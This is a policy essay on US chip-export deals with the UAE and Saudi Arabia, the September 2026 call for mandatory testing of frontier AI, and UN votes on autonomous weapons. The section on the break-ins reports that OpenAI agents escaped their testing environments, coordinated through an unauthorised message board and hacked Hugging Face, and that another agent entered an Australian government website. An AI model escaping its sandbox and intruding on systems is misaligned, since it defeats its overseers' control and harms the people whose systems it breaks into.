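Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, an Abu Dhabi company that builds data centres and AI models. G42 used to work with both American and Chinese suppliers, including Huawei. American officials feared that China could get American technology through G42, and in January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export controls on the company. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, had said a month earlier that it could not work with both sides and would phase out Chinese hardware. G42's investment fund also sold its Chinese holdings.

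In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, according to Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025). The UAE had now given up its Chinese suppliers and given an American company a seat on the board of its main AI firm. In return, the Biden administration licensed Microsoft, not G42, to bring in chips. Microsoft says those licences let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100s (an Nvidia chip from 2020) in the UAE, under cybersecurity and national-security conditions.

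G42 still could not buy the best chips itself. When asked in November 2025 whether the company would get direct access, Smith said he thought that would be "part of G42's future", according to ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE*.

### A campus for American companies

During Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering ten square miles, starting with 1 gigawatt. The first gigawatt alone would well exceed the active capacity of all Africa's data centres. G42 would build the campus and run it with American partners. But the UAE would host far more compute than it controlled, because the agreement reserves the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

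The UAE promised strict measures to stop anyone diverting the chips, and closer checks on who uses them. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. The White House said the UAE would finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Two months earlier, the UAE had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, though that sum also covers energy and manufacturing.

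A week after the visit, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, which would use the first gigawatt of the campus's capacity. Reuters puts its cost at $30 billion. Press reports in May 2025 mentioned up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year for the UAE, a fifth of them for G42, but the US government did not license any for G42 until six months later.

### Licences and a war

Washington approved the chip exports in stages. In September 2025 it let Microsoft ship Nvidia GB300 chips equivalent to another 60,400 of the much older A100s. In November it licensed G42 to buy up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews (2026). The G42 licence was larger because a GB300 is several times as powerful as an A100. But 35,000 GB300s would draw very roughly 70 to 90 megawatts, including their servers and cooling, which is less than half the capacity of the first 200-megawatt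 section of Stargate UAE.

The November approval depended on security assurances and a specially controlled environment for the chips, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026). On 8 May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that the first batch had arrived, presumably meaning chips from that approval, since Microsoft already had thousands in the country. He added, "We are not hedging." The UAE thereby publicly gave up the threat to buy from China, one of its few sources of leverage over Washington, although CNAS counts it among the countries that have built on Chinese open models.

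The United States made its largest concession after war with Iran began in February 2026. Emirati officials had lobbied against the war, but after Iran attacked the UAE with missiles and drones, the UAE joined the American side, carried out dozens of air strikes and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. Its officials asked the White House directly for better export status, citing India, whose status had improved after it became a major defence partner.

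They got it on 10 July. The rule, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets three groups receive advanced chips without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies or contractors;
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

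Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence or a place on the list. The Commerce Department also promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company that helped finance Stargate. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the rule covers satellites and spacecraft as well as weapons and chips.

Another concession is the deadline for G42 to become an American company, mostly owned by American investors. Emirati officials have indicated that it will, but if it hasn't by April, G42 and Core42 will have to reapply to keep their approval.

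This is an unusually clear case of issue linkage. The Commerce Department's rule gives its reasons for agreeing to the UAE's request for chips, including the UAE's role in the campaign against Iran, its investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States and its controls on sensitive exports. The UAE asked for the chips while it was fighting, but it probably was not fighting to get them, since Iran was bombing it.

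Another possible reason is a private investment. Days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Trump later reported $263 million from the sale. Democrats in Congress call this a conflict of interest. The White House denies that, and the official in charge of export controls testified that he had not discussed the chips with the family or the company's executives. If the critics are right, the investment helped the UAE get the chips, along with its official concessions.

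The UAE now has the legal access it wanted, but much less working hardware than it planned. Iranian strikes in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the country, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters reported that by September officials were planning to spread most of the campus across the country and put some of it underground. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned 5 gigawatts, as almost finished in October. The full project could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

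### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia started later than the UAE and has received less. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, in May 2025, just before Trump visited Riyadh. Humain announced a plan with Nvidia for up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips. It also announced a $10 billion plan with AMD for another 500 megawatts.

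Humain also had to wait for US approval to buy chips. In November 2025 the crown prince visited the White House and raised the Saudi investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. That month the two governments signed an AI partnership, and the Commerce Department licensed Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s, the same number as G42, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. The licence-free access of July 2026 applies only to the UAE.

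Humain has since agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's xAI, a frontier developer, and in early 2026 it said it had invested $3 billion in the company. Humain could have used either deal to ask how xAI tests its models, but the announcements were about capacity and money.

### Security terms and safety terms

The public terms of these deals include many restrictions, and officials often describe them with words such as "trusted" and "responsible". Most are security terms, which keep chips and software away from China and other rivals. A safety term would cover what a developer does with the chips. The table compares the terms of the UAE's bargain with some that a host state could have asked for.

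| Term | Where it appears | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| No diversion of chips | May 2025 agreement, export licences, July 2026 rule | Who has the hardware |
| Checks on customers | May 2025 agreement | Who uses the computing power |
| No Chinese AI partners | G42's promises of 2023–24, May 2025 agreement | Who supplies the UAE |
| American ownership of G42 | July 2026 rule | Who controls the company |
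| Independent tests before a model runs on the site | No public term | What a model can do when people start to use it |
| Notice of very large training runs | No public term | What developers are building |
| A right to refuse a model that fails a test | No public term | Whether a developer can run it there |

Washington wanted the first four. They may reduce catastrophe risk a little, because checks on customers could keep a terrorist group from renting thousands of chips, and a well-guarded data centre makes a dangerous model harder to steal. But OpenAI could meet all four and still run an untested model in Abu Dhabi. Some Americans also doubt that the UAE can keep the data centres secure. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE's help against Iran did not prove it could do so.

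Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, has the same emphasis. The UAE and Qatar joined early in 2026 and signed the group's San Francisco Declaration in November, but Saudi Arabia did not sign. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) quotes the declaration's concern with "theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition by hostile actors".

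The closest thing to a safety term is in the Microsoft deal, in which Microsoft and G42 gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about developing AI securely and responsibly. ARY News reports that G42 was working to comply with standards for developing and deploying AI. The public descriptions do not mention a test that a frontier model must pass. G42 also joined the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in 2024, and in 2025 it published a framework with thresholds for biological and cyber risks. That is more than most companies outside the United States and China have done. However, the framework applies to G42's own work, and the most capable models on the campus will come from OpenAI and other American companies.

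It may be unfair to expect more of the UAE. It spent years asking for chips that Washington could refuse, and the Trump administration has little sympathy for rules on AI, so a demand for outside testing might have made Washington less willing to supply them. Such a demand also would not have covered most training, since the Commerce Department describes the campus mainly as a base for serving nearby users, who make up nearly half of the world's population.

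Still, a host country could have required tests of the models that run on its soil, and OpenAI needs the computing capacity. The UAE gave up Chinese partners and promised a majority stake in its national AI company to get chips. No report suggests that it offered anything in exchange for testing, or that it asked for testing and Washington refused.

### What the Gulf states have signed

The UAE has a longer record of AI diplomacy than its chip deals suggest. The UAE and Saudi Arabia both endorsed the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement on severe risks. They also signed the milder New Delhi declaration, along with Oman, as EnterpriseAM reported.

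In July 2025 Majed Al Mesmar, the head of the Emirati telecoms regulator, and Anne Bouverot, France's AI envoy, co-chaired an AI governance meeting in Geneva. Their *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) lists ten conclusions, several of them about inclusion and skills. In the ninth, they argued that governing compute and large models matters more as models become more capable, and they called for "robust risk assessments" in the same sentence as access to compute. They did not say who should assess the models or what should happen after a bad result. They were also summarising a discussion among about 170 countries, so the statement is weak evidence of what the UAE itself wants.

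In November 2026 the UAE signed a declaration on AI and children promoted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Macron said it meant that "no AI should be placed in the hands of children without first being tested", according to The National's *UAE among dozens of countries to sign AI safety declaration* (2026). This is a demand for testing before release, but it protects only children, so a developer could satisfy it by keeping them away from an untested model.

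The strongest evidence of Emirati interest in restraint is that the UAE's foreign minister signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, September 2026), which asks for mandatory testing before deployment. Bahrain's foreign minister also signed, but no one from Saudi Arabia did.

The Emirati government does not seem to have explained why it signed. Two months later, an editorial in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026), called for independent safety assessments and safeguards against cyber and biological threats, because AI's benefits and risks both cross borders. It also argued that regulation should not "impede progress". The editorial is the newspaper's opinion, though it may be close to official thinking.

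The UAE has practical reasons to want tested models, since it is putting them into its ministries and oil industry. It also had less to lose by signing in September than in the spring. It had already obtained its new export status, and the call warned against widening the gap in access to AI's benefits, so the UAE could sign without giving up its main aim. Bahrain was among six states that signed a further call for AI safety in Paris in November, but the UAE and Saudi Arabia were not, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). Neither appears among the governments that took part in the meeting, so they may not have refused to sign.

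### Money in the developers

Gulf funds own stakes in the companies that the September call was aimed at. MGX has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which gives the UAE an interest in their growth. When a developer delays a model, its investors wait longer for revenue, and data centre owners may have expensive chips sitting idle. In October 2026 Peng also presented AI services as a possible export business for the UAE, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

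A sovereign fund has one reason for caution that an ordinary technology investor lacks. It owns assets across the whole economy and belongs to a state with a population to protect, so a catastrophe would hurt it far more than a delay to a few models. But a fund that pressed for a delay would itself bear much of the loss, in returns or goodwill, while every country would share the benefit. Another investor could also take its place in the next funding round.

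In November 2026, six weeks after the UAE signed the call, its companies had a good opportunity to act on it when the state oil company ADNOC and G42 announced a partnership with OpenAI. ADNOC will use OpenAI's models to plan oil production and trading, and Abu Dhabi investment bodies signed separate agreements on financial analysis and public administration. UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026) reports that specialists will keep control over important decisions. This sensible rule governs how ADNOC uses the models, but the reported terms do not require OpenAI to test models before release.

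Emirati investors may prefer to raise such matters in private. A large shareholder can call a chief executive without either of them announcing it. MGX can also obtain a formal role when its stake is large enough, as it did in TikTok's American joint venture, where it has 15% and a board seat. Nobody can rule out that MGX has urged OpenAI or Anthropic to be more careful.

Leaked accounts suggest priorities other than safety. In a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that the prospect of more money could give Gulf investors soft power over the company. He expected pressure to build data centres in the region. Tahnoon's lobbying for chips was also private, but several officials told newspapers about it. If the UAE had pressed half as hard for safety tests, some evidence would probably have surfaced, although reporters have looked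 much harder for stories about chips.

The UAE's main chip deal produced only one board seat, which Brad Smith holds at G42 on behalf of an American investor.

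## The call for control of frontier AI in September 2026

In September 2026, twenty non-developer states, including Kenya, South Africa and the UAE, publicly asked for mandatory tests of frontier models before companies deploy them. The call followed a summer in which AI agents broke into real computer systems. Neither the G77's statements that year nor the New Delhi declaration had contained such a demand, so the September call is the best evidence that states outside the race sometimes ask for caution.

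### The break-ins

In June an agent developed by OpenAI got into an Australian government website and opened public and non-public files. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed this in New York three months later, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The Center on International Cooperation identifies the target as a database of health statistics. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents left their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. The UN's Scientific Panel examined the July attack in September and concluded that it gave no assurance that people can reliably keep such agents under control, the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

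Neither break-in was a catastrophe, but the victim in June was a government that builds no frontier AI. Albanese disclosed that case two days after he signed the call, so most of the other signatories may have had only the July attack in mind. They wrote of AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and gaining access to real-world systems without permission, which closely matches that attack.

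### What the signatories asked for

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September. Støre said they were responding to concerns that people at AI companies had expressed, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The text, on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, contains three requests:

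1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

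Mandatory testing is a demand for restraint, and it is more definite than the expectation at Bletchley that developers would test their models. But it is weaker than the word "mandatory" suggests, because the tests would be part of protocols that the companies write, and no signatory committed to passing a law requiring the tests. The leaders also did not say what should happen to a model that fails.

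The signatories did not ask any company to slow down, delay a model or stop building one. Some of the developers' executives went further in public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of severe consequences if AI development did not slow. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Security Council two days after the launch that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman's standard would apply before a company builds a model, while the signatories asked only for tests before deployment.

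In July, OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was testing them, so a rule requiring tests before deployment would not by itself have prevented the attack. Independent evaluators might have noticed that the testing environment was insecure, but only if they could inspect both the environment and the model.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites to check what states declare. The agency can report a serious breach to the Security Council. An AI agency built on the same lines would leave enforcement to a body in which the United States and China each have a veto. The signatories asked UN members only to "explore" the idea. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the signatories specified no thresholds and that governments would have to negotiate all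 the details.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks this route is too slow. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that politicians have lost control of companies, not of a technology, and that those companies can carry on undisturbed while governments spend years on a treaty. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against computer intrusion, and to threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. His criticism applies most to the European signatories, because EU law already requires developers to have some models evaluated. Kenya has no comparable law, so an international institution may be a more realistic option there.

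### How the call protects access

The signatories wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". Their second request included access to expertise and evaluation for every region. Both passages made the call easier for a government like Kenya's to sign.

Under the clause on benefits, a signatory could consistently support a universal delay and oppose selective export controls. If a developer held back a model everywhere until independent experts had tested it, all countries would wait, but none would fall further behind another. The gap would widen if a developer state let its own companies and allies use a model while keeping it from everyone else, as the United States briefly tried to do with Anthropic's models in June.

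The South Centre had already asked in Geneva for help with evaluating models, mainly so that developing countries could direct AI towards development. The September call combines a similar request with mandatory testing, which would give testers a role in addressing frontier risk.

### Who signed

The call launched with 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Finland's president and prime minister signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission.

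| Region | Countries at the launch |
|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Middle East and Central Asia | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, the UAE |
| Asia-Pacific and North America | Australia, Canada, Singapore |

All twenty are non-developer states, but more than half are European, and most are rich. Five (Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the UAE) belong to the G77, which has more than 130 members. No government from Latin America or South Asia signed at the launch, and only two of the African Union's 55 members did.

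Brazil, India, Nigeria, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia endorsed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, which used strong language on catastrophe, but none of them is on the Finnish list. Bahrain, Kazakhstan and South Africa are on the list, though they had not endorsed the Bletchley declaration.

A government's absence from the list is only weak evidence that it opposes the call. Stubb and Støre may not have approached every government, and a foreign ministry can take weeks to clear a text. France and Britain are not on the list, yet their foreign ministers argued for stronger oversight at the Security Council two days later. The call stayed open to other leaders after its launch, but it is unclear whether any have joined.

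### The Security Council on 23 September

France held the Council's presidency in September and used it to bring ministers together to discuss frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation describes the meeting as the Council's first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* said the key question was whether algorithms interacting with one another could one day start a war.

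Four guests spoke before the governments. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, called the dangers "real and imminent" and asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Altman and Amodei both wanted common standards for assessing frontier models. Amodei also proposed agreements narrow enough for every country to accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Because two leading developers were asking for international standards, any minister who demanded mandatory testing that day would have had influential support.

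The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Pakistan were two of the Council's ten elected members. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* reports the requests of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, and The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026) reports those of Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar. The table sorts the ministers' points.

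| Kind of demand | Congo | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Technological change that does not repeat earlier economic imbalances | Equitable access and a narrower divide in AI |
| Inclusion | A part in shaping standards and norms | Decisions in UN forums open to every state |
| Protective | None reported | Transparent and representative AI |
| Restraint | None reported | "Guardrails", without details, and restraint in military uses |

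Wagner said developing countries must not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and objected to standards set without their input. A developer could address both objections by sharing its technology and consulting more governments, and still release its models as planned.

Dar came closer to asking for restraint. He welcomed the recognition that competition is driving "a race that no one can win safely", and he said everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI. Some people expect non-developer states to press for caution for the same reasons. But Dar concluded that a handful of companies or governments should not decide how to manage those risks. He also warned that a safety agenda could become "a strategy of technological exclusion", and announced that Pakistan was joining China's new AI cooperation organisation as a founding member. The only restraint he explicitly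 asked for concerned armed forces, although he also wanted practical tools to manage the risks of "foundational" AI systems.

Dar's worry about exclusion is reasonable. If only American and British testers decide which models are dangerous, they could keep a useful model from Pakistan while their own governments use it. A rule that applied equally in San Francisco and Islamabad would address much of this worry, but Dar did not propose one in the remarks that The Express Tribune reported.

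Two speeches are too few to show the views of all ten elected members. Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia also held elected seats in 2026 and had signed the call, so at least three of the ten were on record as wanting mandatory tests.

### The case for access after Hugging Face

The summer's main incident also gave governments a new reason to ask for access. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Council that his company had used AI to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. According to The Business Times, the company used a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Delangue called unequal access to powerful AI the greatest danger, both between attackers and defenders and between powerful states and other states.

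A minister in Nairobi or Islamabad could fairly conclude from this that their country needs a capable model of its own, preferably an open one that nobody can switch off. But attackers can download the same model. Delangue also has a commercial reason to prefer this conclusion, because his company's business depends on the sharing of models. Still, he was speaking as the victim of the attack, and a government without good defences would find it hard to ignore him.

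The United States also favoured a form of access in its response to the Council. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said international bodies should focus on sharing best practices to build countries' own capacity. He opposed a global regulator and, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. Non-developer states that mainly want help with skills and institutions could accept part of that offer if it came with funding, but it gave nothing to those that want mandatory testing.

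Russia's representative, in the same report, wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, which would also leave an international institution with little to verify. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, was more encouraging, calling for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

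### Whether the incidents changed the demands

The Council had debated AI a year earlier, on 24 September 2025, before either break-in. South Korea's president chaired that meeting, which had a broader subject. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that Guterres called AI a "double-edged sword" and repeated his call for a treaty against autonomous weapons without human control.

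Britain's position changed most clearly between the two meetings. In 2025 its deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said the only way forward was "resilience", according to the United Nations summary. Resilience means preparing for harm, so it requires nothing of developers. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, put rigorous testing of frontier models and a system of assurance around their development first, more transparency from companies second, and resilience third.

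France moved in the same direction. In 2025 its delegate described AI as a technological revolution that should serve peace and the common good. A year later its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that the development of AI's capabilities must keep pace with people's ability to understand and control the risks. Taken literally, this would require developers to slow down whenever safety research fell behind.

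The United States' position hardly changed. Kratsios had already told the Council in 2025 that his government would "totally reject" centralised control by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

The incidents probably explain some of the change in Britain and France, but the agenda does too, because ministers at a meeting about loss of control will talk more about control than ministers at a general debate. Britain also sent a different minister.

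The comparison is less informative for developing countries. Congo took its seat on the Council only in January 2026. South Africa is a better case because it held the G20 presidency in 2025 and used it mainly to promote AI for development. Less than a year later, its president, Cyril Ramaphosa, signed a call for mandatory testing that cited the recent break-ins. Kenya's signature is less surprising because the country had endorsed the Bletchley declaration and joined the international network of AI safety institutes well before the summer.

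### The General Debate

Delegations could choose their own subjects in the General Assembly's annual debate, so it provides a useful check on the evidence from the Council. Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the debate, said many of the 128 delegations that raised AI had treated it as a question of who designs it, who benefits, who bears the risks and who is accountable for harm. A government can ask all four questions, including the two about risk and responsibility, without wanting any model delayed.

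Demands for access, protection and inclusion usually came together, as they did in remarks by Belize's prime minister, John Briceño. He said well-governed AI could widen access to knowledge and improve public services. He warned that poorly governed AI could deepen inequality, displace workers, expose critical systems and leave developing countries dependent on technologies and rules "designed elsewhere". His concern about critical systems touches on catastrophe risk, since a cyber-attack on a power grid could kill many people, but he did not ask developers for anything specific in the remarks that Reuters reported.

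Leaders had recently heard large promises about what AI could do for their countries. In August, the World Bank said that developing countries could gain a century's worth of development in a decade if they quickly closed gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund's July estimate was more cautious: AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% over ten years in the right circumstances. Even the lower estimate would give a finance minister a reason to mention access to AI in a speech.

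Guterres connected the two sides of the debate by comparing AI with climate change. He described both as chapters in a story about power, including "who has it" and "who is denied it". A few days earlier, he had named runaway AI as an existential threat, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

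The day after the call's launch, Donald Trump told the Assembly that people who had exaggerated global warming were now exaggerating the danger from AI. He also said he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. This meant that the leader of the country where most frontier AI is built had refused the call's main idea.

### What the signatures cost

The signatories attached no condition to their call. They did not say they would close their markets to an untested model, refuse it in their ministries, or withhold electricity, investment or data-centre sites from its developer, although several of them had something to withhold. The UAE was hosting a campus for OpenAI, the European Commission helps set the terms of a very large market, and Norway owns the world's largest sovereign wealth fund. Congo, which did not sign, can restrict cobalt exports, but Wagner attached no condition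 to her requests in the remarks Reuters reported.

Signing carried some risk, however. Kratsios had made the American position plain a year earlier, so every leader who signed knew that Washington would dislike the idea of an international institution. The risk was real for the UAE, which had won licence-free access to American chips only in July. It was smaller because twenty countries shared it, many of them American allies, and because the signatories named neither the United States nor any company.

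The demand also required little of the signatories. Few of them have companies whose models would need the tests, so developers in other countries would do most of the work. They also asked for tests but not a delay, so they avoided saying how long they would wait for a better model. A government that agreed to wait six months for a useful system would have shown more about its priorities.

The signatures therefore show that Kenya, South Africa and the UAE consider frontier AI dangerous enough to call for outside checks, but not that any of them would give up a data centre to secure a safety condition.

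### What followed

Guterres welcomed the call on the day it appeared and repeated its proposal for an institution. The Center on International Cooperation counts a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents among the results of that week. The two governments were already discussing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security before Trump met Xi Jinping on 24 September, so the call had little or no influence on the deal. The deal resembles the shared reporting that the signatories wanted, but only two governments take part.

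Norway followed up with Britain, which had not signed the call. On 12 November ministers from the two countries announced a plan to cooperate on AI. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* lists six areas they committed to explore. The first is computing infrastructure and the second is AI for defence. In the third, the British AI Security Institute and its Norwegian counterpart would share methods for testing models and knowledge about the risks of advanced AI. The ministers also hoped that British and Norwegian "initiatives" would reinforce cooperation in international bodies. "Initiatives" may refer to the call, but none of the six areas provides for mandatory tests or a new institution.

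Even the two governments that launched the call want access for themselves. In *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, Finland's foreign minister argued that Europe must have enough computing power when markets or politics turn against it, much as a country secures other essentials before a crisis. She said this had nothing to do with the race for frontier AI. A government can seek both control and access, but it will often need the same American companies for the computing power and for the tests.

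Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye signed the call and are also G20 members. They could ask for mandatory testing again in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, this time in a negotiation that includes both the United States and China. Miliband told the Council that Britain would make AI central to its presidency and was working towards a single set of global principles and standards.

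## Autonomous weapons, where many of these states ask for restraint

Twenty countries launched the September call for tests of frontier models. A month later, 163 countries voted in a UN committee to support negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Most non-developer states do ask the powerful to limit this technology, and they have done so every year since 2023.

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding to strike them. After a person switches it on, it attacks when its sensors detect something that fits a target description. That person may not know what it will hit, or when or where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A drone whose pilot chooses each target does not qualify, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

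Votes on restricting autonomous weapons show whether these governments will ask for limits on a technology they consider dangerous. A vote in favor is not a demand for restraint on frontier AI, because the restrictions would bind armies and arms makers and would not stop OpenAI from releasing an untested model.

### The regional positions

In February 2023, governments from Latin America and the Caribbean met in Belén, Costa Rica, and issued a communiqué calling for urgent negotiation of a binding treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. They left the exact list to the negotiators. West African governments also called for a binding treaty in their Freetown communiqué, issued in Sierra Leone in April 2024. Both groups insisted that people keep meaningful control over the use of force, which would rule out weapons without such control.

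The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

Thirty of the 33 Latin American and Caribbean states and 51 of the 54 African states voted for the UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). No state in either region voted against it. African states were much less united over Russia's draft on civilian AI in November 2026.

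### The votes

Governments vote on the subject twice, first in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then in the full Assembly.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | 152 for, 4 against, 11 abstaining | A report collecting governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstaining | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstaining | Informal consultations |
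| 2025 | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | Completing the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163 for, 5 against | Due in December | Negotiations on an instrument |

The request became stronger over these four years, but support barely changed. If governments had voted for it only because it was harmless, some of them should have stopped by 2026. The United States did, voting in favor in 2024 and against in 2025. In 2026 the opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

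The next table shows how six non-developer states voted. The 2023 votes are from the committee, as reported in the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, and the votes for other years are from the full Assembly. The UN's summaries for 2023 and 2025 name only the states that opposed or abstained, so some entries could mean either a vote in favor or an absence.

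| State | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Against | Abstained | For |
| Brazil | For or absent | For | For (co-sponsor) |
| South Africa | For or absent | For | For or absent |
| Kenya | For or absent | For | For or absent |
| UAE | Abstained | For | For or absent |
| Saudi Arabia | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |

None of the six voted against the 2026 resolution.

Voting for a resolution takes little effort, and no government appears to have offered or withheld anything to get these weapons banned. But some supporters have done more than vote. Brazil co-sponsored the 2025 resolution, and in 2026 it joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing that treaty negotiations begin. Sierra Leone hosted a conference and also co-sponsored the 2025 resolution. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025)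 lists all 31 co-sponsors. Twelve were from Latin America and the Caribbean, but only two, Sierra Leone and Cabo Verde, were from Africa.

### India's resistance to a treaty

India has gone from opposing the resolution to supporting it, but it has not endorsed a treaty and has called a binding one premature. Explaining its 2025 vote, India (2025) said that the right place to discuss these weapons was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which governments can agree to ban particular weapons. It wanted a balance between "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives".

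The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, so India could block a treaty there, whereas in the General Assembly it has one vote among 193. India has not given this as its reason for preferring the CCW, but a state that may want these weapons has an interest in keeping a veto.

India also thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns in 2025. That year's text directed governments to the CCW and did not order another round of consultations outside it, which disappointed Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups. The change in the text may therefore explain India's vote in favor better than any change in India's position.

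India also said it did not accept obligations under human-rights law in armed conflict, including over the use of AI, when it explained its vote on a separate resolution about military AI. It accepts that humanitarian law, the rules on the conduct of war, applies. A treaty that relied on human-rights law would therefore be harder for India to join.

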